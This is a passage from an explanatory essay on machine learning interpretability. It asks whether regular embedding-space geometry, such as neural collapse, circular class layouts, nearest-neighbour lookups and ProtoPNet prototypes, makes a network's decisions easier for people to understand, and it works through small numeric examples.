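# Does regular geometry in embedding spaces make neural network decisions easier to understand?

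## What an embedding space is and why its shape might explain a decision

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer, using weights set during training, to produce a new list of numbers. This list is the input's embedding at that layer, and the embedding space contains all such lists. A list of three numbers is a point in ordinary space. Real networks use lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the same geometry applies to them, although we can't picture it.

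The embedding is a good place to start explaining a network's decision. In a feedforward network, where information only moves forward, each layer fully determines everything after it, as Bau (2024) points out in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*. So whatever the network took from the photograph and used later is somewhere in the embedding. But its numbers have no labels. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs improve, and no one decides what the 212th number should stand for. People also have weak intuitions about long lists of numbers, which is why Conklin (2025) argues in *Information Structure in Mappings* that an account of an embedding space must connect with things people already understand.

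Many researchers hope that the shape of an embedding space can make up for the missing labels. If a short rule describes how the embeddings are arranged, a person might be able to use that arrangement to work out the reasons for a decision.

### From three numbers to a decision

A hypothetical network sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and its last embedding has three numbers. Photo A has the embedding (3, 1, 2), photo B has (6, 2, 4) and photo C has (2, 3, 2).

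There are two common ways to measure how alike these are. Euclidean distance is the straight-line length between two points. From A to C it is √(1 + 4 + 0), about 2.2, and from A to B it is √(9 + 1 + 4), about 3.7. Cosine similarity ignores length and compares direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the dot product (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results) and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. B is A doubled, so their cosine similarity is exactly 1, while that of A and C is about 0.84. Which point is nearest to A depends on the measure, because C is closer by distance and B is closer by angle.

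The network itself picks a class with its readout, the last step of a classifier. For each class the readout computes a score, the logit:

logit = w · h + b

where h is the embedding, w is that class's list of weights and b is a constant. The class with the highest logit wins. Suppose the cat weights are (2, −1, 0) with b = 1, and the dog weights are (−1, 2, 1) with b = 0.

| Photo | Embedding | Cat logit | Dog logit | Decision |
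|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1, 2) | 6 | 1 | cat |
| B | (6, 2, 4) | 11 | 2 | cat |
| C | (2, 3, 2) | 2 | 6 | dog |

For photo A, the cat score is 5 points higher than the dog score. Subtracting one from the other term by term shows that the first number contributes +9, the second −3, the third −2 and the constants +1. This account of the last step is complete and exact, but it is close to useless because nobody knows what the first number represents.

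### Five kinds of regularity

Regular geometry is where researchers look for the missing names. It comes in five main kinds:

- **Tight clusters:** embeddings of one class sit close together and far from other classes, with neural collapse, where each class shrinks towards a single point, as the extreme.
- **Convex regions:** if two embeddings belong to a category, so does every point on the straight line between them.
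- **Separate axes:** each coordinate tracks one factor of variation, such as size or colour.
- **Straight directions:** moving along one vector increases one nameable property, which is the core of the linear representation hypothesis.
- **Smooth curves:** embeddings of a continuous or cyclic concept, such as the days of the week, lie along a curve or surface.

Some of these have much stronger evidence than others. *Capsule Lens* (2026) says the field as a whole has overarching hypotheses with "suggestive yet partial evidence".

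### Where the idea comes from

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted two ways of storing concepts in a network. A local representation gives each concept its own unit. A distributed representation spreads each concept over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. They argued for distributed representations partly because these help a network generalise. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the change in its weights also affects what it infers about gorillas, because the patterns for the two animals are similar. They also warned that a builder who has wired in every connection by hand may feel that they understand the network, but if the whole distributed pattern produces its behaviour, "this understanding can often be illusory".

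In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) let a network find its own patterns. The training data were statements about two family trees, each linking two people by a relationship, and the input code made every pair of people equally similar. The learned patterns made explicit the features that the statements only implied. Hinton was careful about naming these features. One can list the people for whom a unit is active and ask whether dividing people that way helps to express the regularities of the family, instead of declaring that the unit means "old".

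The best-known example of this idea comes from word vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took vectors from a language model trained on 320 million words of broadcast news and used arithmetic to solve analogies. To complete "man is to king as woman is to…", they subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", added the vector for "woman", and looked for the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result, which was very close to the vector for "queen". On 8,000 grammatical analogies, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", their best vectors gave the right answer 39.6% of the time, whereas guessing would succeed a small fraction of a percent of the time. The regularity was therefore real, though most answers were wrong. The test covered only the vectors, so it didn't show why the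 model predicted any particular word.

By 2025 the link between shape and meaning had become background knowledge. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) mentions in passing that distances, angles and clusters correspond to relationships of meaning. Work from 2026 claims more. *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), a set of posts from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, presents curved geometry as a way to understand and control AI systems. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that training embeddings towards an ideal shape corrected a language model's errors on two tasks without direct training on the answers.

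### The argument in four premises

To get from "the embeddings have a regular shape" to "people understand the decision better", one needs roughly the following:

1. The decision is a simple function of the embedding.
2. A regular embedding has a short description in terms people can name.
3. The decision depends on the things that the description names.
4. A person who has the description predicts or corrects the model better than a person without it.

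None of these guarantees the others. Simplicity is automatic at the last embedding, because the readout is one weighted sum. It may fail badly for an embedding from an early layer, however regular its shape, because many more layers of arithmetic separate that embedding from the output.

A simple function can also lack any description in human terms, as the cat and dog network showed. In other cases, more than one description may fit. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a model whose failures fit two geometric explanations equally well. The embeddings may have flattened into fewer dimensions, or the surface they lie on may have moved, and pointing to the geometry does not show which happened.

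A decision may not depend on a pattern in the embeddings, even one that is easy to recognise. Suppose the cat and dog network had a fourth number that perfectly tracked the brightness of the photo, with a weight of zero for both classes. The embeddings would line up from dark to bright, but that pattern would not affect the decision. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) lists many findings about curved embeddings and then notes that there has been "minimal work" to justify their causal role in behaviour. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) starts from much the same complaint and reports experiments meant to address it.

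Even when embeddings are regular and a decision can be described simply and accurately, the description may not help a person understand the decision. Consider a hypothetical network that flags chest scans for a second look. One number in its last embedding tracks how rough the lung tissue looks at a very fine scale, and the network flags a scan whenever that number exceeds 0.62. The embeddings lie in order along a straight line. The decision is a simple function of the embedding, the description fits in one sentence and uses an everyday word, and changing the number changes the decision. A radiologist reads this description and predicts which of 100 new scans the network will flag. Because human eyes cannot grade roughness that finely, the radiologist matches the network on 70 scans, exactly as many as before reading the description, and is no better at picking out the scans that the network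 got wrong.

Size can have the same effect. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because nobody can work through a large enough one in reasonable time. A readout over 4,000 perfectly labelled coordinates is only a weighted sum, but nobody can compute it in their head.

### Testing for faithfulness

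An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the decision depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes that explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

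A common test is erasure. The experimenter removes whatever is important according to the explanation and checks that the decision changes, then removes what is unimportant and checks that the decision stays the same. Suppose someone explains the decision on photo A by its first number. Setting that number to zero gives a cat logit of 0 and a dog logit of 4, so the decision flips and the explanation passes. If someone else explains the decision by the third number, setting that number to zero leaves cat at 6 and drops dog to −1. Cat now leads by more than before, so this explanation fails. Steering extends the idea to any layer. The experimenter changes an embedding inside the running network and observes how the output changes. If an explanation can itself make predictions, as a small decision tree can, a simpler check is to count how often they match the model's.

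Jacovi and Goldberg rule out asking people whether an explanation looks faithful, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. By this standard, an expert's approval of a map of clusters is evidence only that the map is plausible. They also refuse to exempt models whose designers call them inherently interpretable, which matters here because designers often build in regular geometry on purpose. They concede only that faithfulness should come in degrees, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find some input on which it goes wrong.

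### Testing for simulatability

Simulatability is how well a person who has seen an explanation can predict the model's output on new inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two tasks for measuring it. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and works out what would have to change for the model to give a different one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the counterfactual task easier to run at scale by having the experimenters edit the input and the person predict what the model will do with the edited version.

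Their design guards against several sources of inflated results. Participants made predictions on the same items before and after seeing explanations, so the first round served as a baseline. In the forward test, the explained examples were separate from the test items, because many explanations reveal the answer. The model was wrong on half of the forward test items, so a participant who always gave the correct label would match its output only half the time. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) similarly notes of its own study with bird photographs that a participant can identify the bird correctly and still fail to predict the model's mistake.

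One of the five methods that Hase and Bansal tested directly uses embedding geometry. It classifies an input by the closest prototype, a stored example in embedding space, and shows that example to the participant. Participants' accuracy on the counterfactual test rose by 9.5 percentage points, from an average baseline of about 63%, while accuracy on the forward test fell by 2.6 points. The study had only about thirty students, and the margins of error were around nine points either way, so the gain is encouraging but uncertain, and the fall is well within the margin of error. Participants also rated how well each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did", but the researchers found no evidence that these ratings predicted who would answer correctly.

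Helping people predict a model's answers also does not show that an explanation is faithful. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that people predicted a language model's answers to altered questions more accurately after reading the model's own explanations. Earlier work had given reasons to doubt that such explanations reflect how the model reaches its answers. For the chest scan network, the description was faithful but did not improve prediction.

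Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a second model in place of the person. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model with the same architecture as the model being explained. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can bypass the explanation. A high score from a second model is therefore weak evidence that a person would understand the decision.

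### Similar judgments of similarity

A map of embeddings that places leopards next to jaguars and far from lorries matches people's own sense of what resembles what. Researchers can measure this agreement by asking people to rate the similarity of pairs of pictures and comparing the ratings with the cosine similarities of the embeddings. A close match does not necessarily explain the network's decision about a single input, because the readout may give heavy weight to a difference between embeddings that barely affects their cosine similarity.

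Two photographs with embeddings (10, 10, 0.5) and (10, 10, −0.5) have a cosine similarity of 0.998. Suppose a network's readout computes a logit by multiplying the third coordinate by 8 and ignoring the other two, and the network accepts a photograph when its logit is positive. The logits are 4 and −4, so the network accepts the first photograph and rejects the second. A person who judged the photographs nearly identical would agree closely with the network's similarity score but would not know why the network accepted only one of them.

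## Classes that collapse to single points

Neural collapse is the extreme case of tight clusters. An image classifier usually stops making mistakes on its training photographs well before training ends. Further training can still lower the loss (the number that training minimizes), because the loss also depends on how far the correct logit is ahead of the others. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured the last-layer embeddings during this late phase and found that they settled into the same arrangement on multiple datasets.

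### The four properties

Suppose there are K classes, and measure every embedding from the average of the K class means, so that this average becomes the origin. A collapsing network approaches four properties, which researchers label NC1 to NC4:

- **NC1:** the embeddings of all training examples of a class shrink to their class mean.
- **NC2:** the class means have equal lengths, and every two of them form the same angle, which is as wide as it can be for all pairs at once.
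- **NC3:** each class's readout weights point in the same direction as its class mean, with one common scale for all classes.
- **NC4:** the network picks the class whose mean is nearest to the embedding.

The arrangement in NC2 is a simplex (in full, a simplex equiangular tight frame). Its angle is easy to work out. Set the length of every mean to 1 and write c for the cosine between any two of them. The means add up to zero, because the origin is their average, so

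0 = ‖m₁ + m₂ + … + m_K‖² = K + K(K − 1)c

The first term is the sum of the K products of a mean with itself, each equal to 1. The second is the sum of the K(K − 1) products of two different means, each equal to c. So c = −1/(K − 1). Two class means point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and four point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where the cosine between any two is −1/3.

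### How widely networks collapse

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, using three standard designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each of the 21 combinations of design and dataset, they kept the network with the best final test accuracy. During training, the spread within classes shrank relative to the spread between them, the cosines moved towards −1/(K − 1), and the readout weights lined up with the class means. On test images, the share of decisions that departed from the nearest-mean rule fell towards zero. Test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points after the training error vanished, though it fell in three of the 21 combinations, two of them on ImageNet.

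The four properties are still the standard description. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) uses them unchanged and notes that earlier layers show a weaker form of collapse. Theorists have also studied more realistic networks. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that when training penalises large weights, the best possible solutions for ResNets and transformers are approximately collapsed, and more so as the networks get deeper. A given training run may never reach these solutions.

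Whether a network collapses fully depends partly on the optimizer, the algorithm that updates its weights. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3,900 training runs, in which networks trained with SGD and Adam collapsed but those trained with AdamW, a popular variant of Adam, did not collapse fully. Adam and AdamW differ in how they apply weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero. Adam adds this pull to the gradient before rescaling it, while AdamW applies it to the weights separately. In the AdamW run that came closest to collapse, the classes were about as tight and as evenly spread as with the other optimizers. But the readout weights had not lined up with the class means, scoring 0.49 on a measure where zero is perfect alignment, against 0.17 for Adam. Collapse is a matter of degree, since no real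 run brings these measures to exactly zero.

Language models don't meet the conditions for a perfect simplex. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists three: K is at most one more than the number of coordinates in the embedding, every class has equally many examples, and inputs with nearly identical embeddings share a label. A model that predicts the next word fails the last two, because "the" is far more common than "teapot" and the same phrase can continue in many ways. It usually fails the first as well, because its vocabulary has more words than its embedding has coordinates.

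### Why the highest logit picks the nearest mean

NC4 follows from the other properties by a short calculation. Write h for an embedding, measured from the same origin as before. Its squared distance to the mean of class k is

‖h − m_k‖² = ‖h‖² − 2(m_k · h) + ‖m_k‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last, because the means have equal lengths. Only the middle term varies, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest m_k · h. By NC3, the readout weights of class k are α m_k, where α is a positive number shared by all classes. If the constants are also equal across classes, the logit of class k is α(m_k · h) + b, which is largest for the class with the nearest mean.

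Take three classes with unit means 120 degrees apart, α = 1 and b = 0, and an input with embedding h = (0.8, 0.3).

| Class | Class mean | Logit | Distance from h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 2 | (−0.50, 0.87) | −0.14 | 1.42 |
| 3 | (−0.50, −0.87) | −0.66 | 1.75 |

Ranking the classes by logit gives the same order as ranking them by distance, with class 1 first in both. This requires the class means to have equal lengths. If two classes had means (1, 0) and (3, 0), with readout weights equal to the means, an embedding at (1.2, 0) would be much nearer to the first mean but would get logits of 1.2 and 3.6, so the network would choose the second class. The same rule holds for any class means of equal length, whatever the angles between them, even if some of the means are close together.

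### What the rule explains

One sentence can now explain a decision: the network called this photograph a husky because its embedding was nearer to the average husky embedding than to any other class average. When the conditions hold, this explanation is faithful to the readout, and it replaces a sum over hundreds of unlabelled numbers with a comparison that is easy to understand. Prototype networks make a similar comparison by design, using stored examples.

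The rule also holds under weaker conditions than the full simplex. Zhao and colleagues found that NC4 held whenever training accuracy approached 100%, whether or not the other three properties did. This helps anyone explaining a network trained with AdamW, but it also means that agreement with the rule is weak evidence for the rest of the geometry.

The rule starts from the embedding, but most of what people want to know happens earlier, when the network turns the photograph into an embedding. In the example with three classes, moving h by 0.54 straight towards the second mean's side of the boundary would change the decision, but nobody can tell from this what would have to change in the photograph. A person also can't use the rule to predict the decision on a new photograph by looking at it, because they would first need to know where the network will place it in the embedding space.

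Of two networks trained to recognise huskies, one might respond to the animal's face and fur and the other to snow, because nearly all the huskies in its training set were photographed outdoors in winter. Both can collapse their huskies to a single point. The same one-line explanation would then be accurate for both, but no one could tell from it that the second network will fail on a husky in a kitchen.

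*On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites evidence that collapse also appears when researchers assign the training labels at random, so it doesn't require a real connection between inputs and labels. A teapot randomly labelled "husky" then sits with everything else given that label, and it is nearest to the husky mean only because the network memorised arbitrary labels.

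*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) contains a construction that takes this further, although it was introduced for another purpose. It adds layers to any trained classifier that replace the last embedding with a list of zeros and a single 1 at the position of the chosen class. Every input then lands on one of K points, which form an exact simplex when measured from their average. The extended network makes the same decisions as the original for the same reasons, so it is no easier to understand, even though the geometry at its last layer is perfect.

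### Huskies, wolves and teapots

A full simplex creates a second problem for anyone explaining a network's decisions, because the distances between class means don't show which classes are similar. With 1,000 classes, the cosine between any two class means is −1/999, or about −0.001. If the means have length 1, every pair is about 1.415 apart, so the husky mean is as far from the wolf mean as from the teapot mean.

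Papyan and colleagues describe the same fact as a lack of any tendency to confuse some pairs of classes more than others. That may be desirable in a classifier, but people make sense of categories partly by knowing which ones are alike, and a simplex carries no information about that. Swapping "wolf" and "teapot" would leave every distance and angle between the class means unchanged.

An individual embedding can still have a runner-up class. For the embedding (0.8, 0.3), which is off its class mean, the second-highest logit belongs to class 2, so an explainer could report class 2 as the runner-up. At the class mean, (1, 0), the logits are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the other two classes tie. Training examples get closer to this tie as the collapse tightens.

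Less symmetric arrangements can place similar classes closer together. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows that when there are too many classes for a simplex, the class means spread out so that the closest pair is as far apart as possible. Four classes in two dimensions end up at the corners of a square, where each class has two neighbours and one opposite, so it matters whether "wolf" is next to "husky" or across from it. Gao and colleagues found that networks with different assignments of classes to positions performed very differently on new data, even when all had reached the best performance on the training set.

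### Structure inside a collapsed class

Real networks only approach the simplex, and the remaining variation can be informative. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes into dissimilar pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained a ResNet on the five merged labels until it collapsed into five clusters by the usual measures. Inside each cluster, the two original classes still formed separate groups, even after 1,000 passes through the training data.

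To measure how much had survived, the researchers split each cluster in two automatically, without using the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups, matched the groups to the original classes in the most favourable way, and tested the classifier on new photographs. It was right more than 93% of the time, about as often as a network of the same design trained on all ten labels from the start.

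They also ran the reverse experiment, splitting each of the ten classes at random to make twenty labels. The embeddings first gathered into ten clusters and only later separated into twenty. At the end of training, the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes. Full symmetry would have made all twenty clusters equally distant from one another, so some information about similarity had survived between classes as well as within them.

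The structure that remains after classes collapse partly reflects how similar the classes are. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on 20 natural groups of classes, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed together, while buses, pickup trucks and trains were visibly separate from them. Crabs and lobsters also mixed. They concluded that similarity in the network agreed well with human judgments, but they based this on plots and did not collect ratings from people. The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, so it also depends on the network's design.

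This is a good reply to the claim that collapse erases everything except the label, but it is less useful for explaining a decision. The readout in the merged experiment has one set of weights for "airplane or dog", so once the two groups nearly coincide, their logits are almost the same. Inspecting the cluster can reveal that the network tells airplanes from dogs, but that difference has almost no influence on the answer, so it can't be the reason for it.

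There is also evidence that collapse damages finer distinctions in practice. Hui and colleagues trained networks to separate animals from objects, saved them at different stages, and then trained each version further to recognise eight specific classes. Versions that had collapsed more did worse on the new task. The 93% result came from different groups, which may explain the apparent conflict. Cats and horses have more in common than cats and ships, and the mixed-up bicycles and motorcycles suggest that similar classes blend more thoroughly when they share a label.

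### New inputs do not collapse

NC1 describes training examples, but people usually want explanations for inputs the network has never seen. Hui and colleagues measured the spread within classes, relative to the spread between them, separately for training and test images. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, this relative spread approached zero on training images but levelled off well above zero on test images. They found the same gap across their other datasets and network designs. With more training images, the test spread fell but the training spread at the end of training rose, so tight clusters in the training data don't show that new data will cluster tightly.

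There is some disagreement about whether collapse carries over to test examples. Galanti, György and Hutter reported in 2021 that it does, and that it even carries over to new classes. Part of the dispute is over definitions. For Hui and colleagues, collapse requires the spread to vanish as training continues indefinitely on a fixed number of examples, so a spread that shrinks as the dataset grows does not qualify.

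The nearest-mean rule still works despite the scatter, because it depends only on where the embedding lies relative to the means. Papyan and colleagues checked it on test images, as described above, and found close agreement. But a new husky image lands near the husky point, not exactly on it, and its position may contain information, such as a shift towards "wolf", that a collapsed training example has mostly lost.

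### A circle in place of the simplex

When an exact rule relates the classes, as in arithmetic, a network can learn a more informative shape than a simplex. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) studied networks that add two numbers modulo 97, as on a clock with 97 hours, so 90 + 10 gives 3. Each of the 97 possible answers is a class, so a simplex would need 96 dimensions, but the trained network uses two. Its readout weights are equally spaced around a circle, as are the embeddings of the numbers it adds.

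Tan and colleagues explain this as a trade between separating the classes and keeping the weights simple. Neighbours on the circle are close together, which makes the loss worse, but only by about 0.24 in their worked example, and this penalty hardly grows with the number of classes. Against that, they measured the complexity of the readout weights by the nuclear norm, which grows when a set of vectors spreads over more dimensions. It is about 13.9 for the circle and 96.5 for the simplex. Training minimises the loss plus λ times the complexity, where λ is the strength of the penalty. The circle therefore wins once λ exceeds

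0.236 / (96.50 − 13.93) ≈ 0.0029

which is a mild penalty.

The circle is far better than the simplex for explaining the network's decisions. Each step around it adds the same amount to the answer, though not necessarily 1, so the neighbour of 3 might be 8 and the next one 13. Neighbouring classes have a cosine of about 0.998 and nearly opposite ones about −1, whereas in a simplex every pair would have a cosine of about −0.01. A person who finds the circle learns how the answers are related and gets a strong hint about how the network computes them, because adding numbers on a clock amounts to adding angles. The class vectors also have equal lengths, so choosing the class with the nearest direction works just as well as in the simplex.

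The theory assumes a prime modulus, equally common classes, and readout weights that already point along the embeddings, so it doesn't predict which shape to expect for photographs. It does show that a network can classify inputs using an arrangement that reflects the task, and that the most symmetric arrangement is not always the most efficient.

### No test with people

Papyan and colleagues listed "better interpretability" among the benefits of collapse. They supported the other benefits, accuracy and robustness, with measurements, but the interpretability claim rests on the simplicity of the mathematics. They did not test whether anyone understood the networks better, and no later study appears to have done so either.

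A fair test would compare networks that differ in collapse and little else. Zhao and colleagues have already produced suitable candidates by blending Adam and AdamW in different proportions while keeping total weight decay fixed. As Adam's share grew, most measures of collapse improved smoothly, while accuracy on held-out data barely changed. Researchers could give participants the same kind of explanation for networks at both ends of that range and count how often they predict each network's mistakes on new images.

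## Explaining a decision by its nearest examples

The nearest-class-mean rule can describe a decision accurately, but it gives a person nothing to look at because no photograph corresponds to a class mean. An explainer can use real examples instead. When a network classifies a new photograph as a husky, the explainer can show it beside the training photographs whose embeddings are closest to its own, and a person can look for what they have in common.

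One of the two main ways to do this is to train an ordinary network and look up the input's nearest neighbours afterwards. The other is to build the comparison into the network, so that the class scores depend directly on how close the input is to stored examples.

### Looking up neighbours layer by layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed a lookup method that works with any trained classifier:

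1. Run every training example through the network and store its embedding at each layer.
2. Do the same for the new input.
3. At each layer, find the k training examples whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to that of the new input. Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75.
4. For each candidate label, count the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. A high count means that the training data give the candidate little support.
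5. Make the same count for a few hundred labelled examples kept out of training, using their true labels. The candidate's support is the share of these examples whose count is at least as high.
6. Choose the label with the most support.

Suppose a network's three layers give 225 neighbours in all, of which 200 are huskies and 20 are wolves. The count against "husky" is then 25, and the count against "wolf" is 205. If, out of 750 held-out examples, 600 have counts of 25 or more and 15 have counts of 205 or more, the support is 0.8 for "husky" and 0.02 for "wolf". The method therefore answers "husky".

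This procedure barely changed accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, it scored 90.9%, against 90.6% for the original network. The support for the winning label was also informative. When the researchers gave letters to a model trained on digits, this support averaged 6%, while the network's own probability for its answer averaged 33%. They also looked for test images where the method strongly supported a label other than the official one, and every such image they display has a wrong or ambiguous official label.

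Whether a list of neighbours is a faithful explanation depends on which decision it is meant to explain. In the six-step method, the neighbours' labels determine the answer, so the neighbours are the evidence for it. The original network applies its readout to the last embedding without looking up any neighbours, so the list only describes where that embedding lies.

### A football and ten basketball players

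Papernot and McDaniel demonstrate interpretability mainly with an ordinary ResNet and a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium. The network classified the photograph as "basketball", which earlier researchers had reported as an example of racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten training photographs in the "basketball" class that were nearest to it in the last hidden layer. Seven of the players were Black and three were white, and many of the photographs had a ball of similar colour in the air.

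The researchers suspected that the ball mattered, so they cropped it out of the picture. The network then classified the cropped picture as "racket", and the nearest photographs in that class showed white tennis players on grass, dressed in white, with one hand raised.

The crop tested the cause that the neighbours suggested. It is the stronger evidence because the basketball photographs also resembled the original in clothing, arm position and, in most cases, skin colour, and a list of neighbours cannot show which resemblance led to the prediction. Papernot and McDaniel accept that their result does not rule out bias. They searched for neighbours only within the predicted class, so the list could not show whether photographs from other classes were closer. They did not test whether seeing the neighbours helped anyone predict the network's answers.

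After neural collapse, differences that the readout practically ignores determine which training husky is nearest to a new photograph in the last layer. An explainer could search an earlier layer instead, but more computation separates that layer from the decision.

### The same decisions with different neighbours

A network's decisions don't determine which examples are nearest. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that the cosine similarities of learned embeddings can be arbitrary even when their dot products are unique. The problem comes from making predictions by multiplying two learned matrices, rather than from cosine similarity itself. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, so the same predictions can come with different cosine similarities.

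A readout has this form. Put the embeddings in the rows of a matrix A and the readout weights of the classes in the rows of a matrix B. Leaving out the constants, the logits are the entries of ABᵀ. Now choose a positive number for each coordinate and put these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix D. Multiply each coordinate of every embedding by its number, and divide the same coordinate of every weight vector by it. The new logits are

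(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = A D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = ABᵀ

so every prediction stays the same, while the angles between embeddings can change a great deal.

In a small example, a network embeds each photo as two numbers and has cat weights (2, 1) and dog weights (1, 3). A new photo at (1, 1) gets a cat logit of 3 and a dog logit of 4, so the network classifies it as a dog. Of the two training photos, P at (1, 0) has a cat logit of 2 and a dog logit of 1, so it is classified as a cat, and Q at (0, 1) has a cat logit of 1 and a dog logit of 3, so it is classified as a dog. The table shows what happens to the new photo when the first coordinate of every embedding changes and the weights change to compensate.

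| First coordinate | New photo | Cosine with P (cat) | Cosine with Q (dog) | Cat logit | Dog logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 3 | 4 |
| Multiplied by 3 | (3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.32 | 3 | 4 |
| Divided by 3 | (0.33, 1) | 0.32 | 0.95 | 3 | 4 |

After the multiplication, the most similar training photo is a cat, but the network still outputs "dog" with exactly the same logits. For a general multiplier d, the cosine with P is d/√(d² + 1), which can take any value between 0 and 1. Euclidean distance also depends on the multiplier. Multiplying by 3 leaves P at a distance of 1 from the new photo but moves Q from 1 to 3.

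Ordinary networks allow this rescaling. Many of them compute each number in the last embedding as a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero. Tripling the weights and the constant behind one of these numbers triples the number, and dividing its readout weights by three cancels the change. Training often favours one scaling, because a penalty on large weights is smaller for some scalings than for others. The explainer's choice of dog then depends partly on a training setting unrelated to dogs.

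In language models, word frequency can also bias cosine similarity. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that, for embeddings from the widely used language model BERT, cosine similarity understated how similar frequent words were compared with human judgments, even after they controlled for words with several meanings. Cosine similarity is more reliable in some embedding spaces than in others, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether it is reliable for a particular model.

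### Building the comparison into the network

A network can remove this freedom by computing its class scores from the distances, because any rescaling that changes the distances then changes the scores. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) designed such a network, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species.

ProtoPNet compares parts of images. A standard image network first turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of embeddings, one for each patch. The network also stores ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all, and each prototype is a vector of the same length as a patch embedding. For each prototype p, the network measures the distance to all 49 patch embeddings z and converts it into a similarity score:

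s = log( (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) )

Here ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The network keeps only the highest score among the 49 patches, which measures how strongly the prototype is present somewhere in the photograph. With ε = 0.0001, for instance, the scores would be:

| Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
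| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

The score falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so a few very close matches count for more than many loose ones.

The last step is a weighted sum. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores of the prototypes, the logit of class k is

logit_k = w_k1 s₁ + w_k2 s₂ + …

For most of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. A final stage adjusts these weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that the network relies mainly on evidence for a species rather than evidence against the others.

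In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 against a prototype of its wing. With weights of 1, these matches would add 10.891 points to the woodpecker's logit. If there were no other matches and a rival species had 8 points, a person could check by arithmetic that the network would choose the woodpecker and that removing the head match would reverse the decision.

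Training explicitly encourages regular geometry here. One term in the training objective favors embeddings in which every training photograph has a patch close to a prototype of its own species, and another favors embeddings in which patches are far from the prototypes of other species. The procedure then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from a training photograph of the same species, so each prototype can be displayed as a real piece of a photograph.

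Across six standard designs, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same design without prototypes, and in two cases it was higher. Chen and colleagues argue that the explanations are faithful because the network uses them to classify. This is true of the similarity scores and the weighted sum, but not of the picture a person sees, because the network compares embeddings and never compares the pieces of photograph directly.

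### Two patches that look alike to whom?

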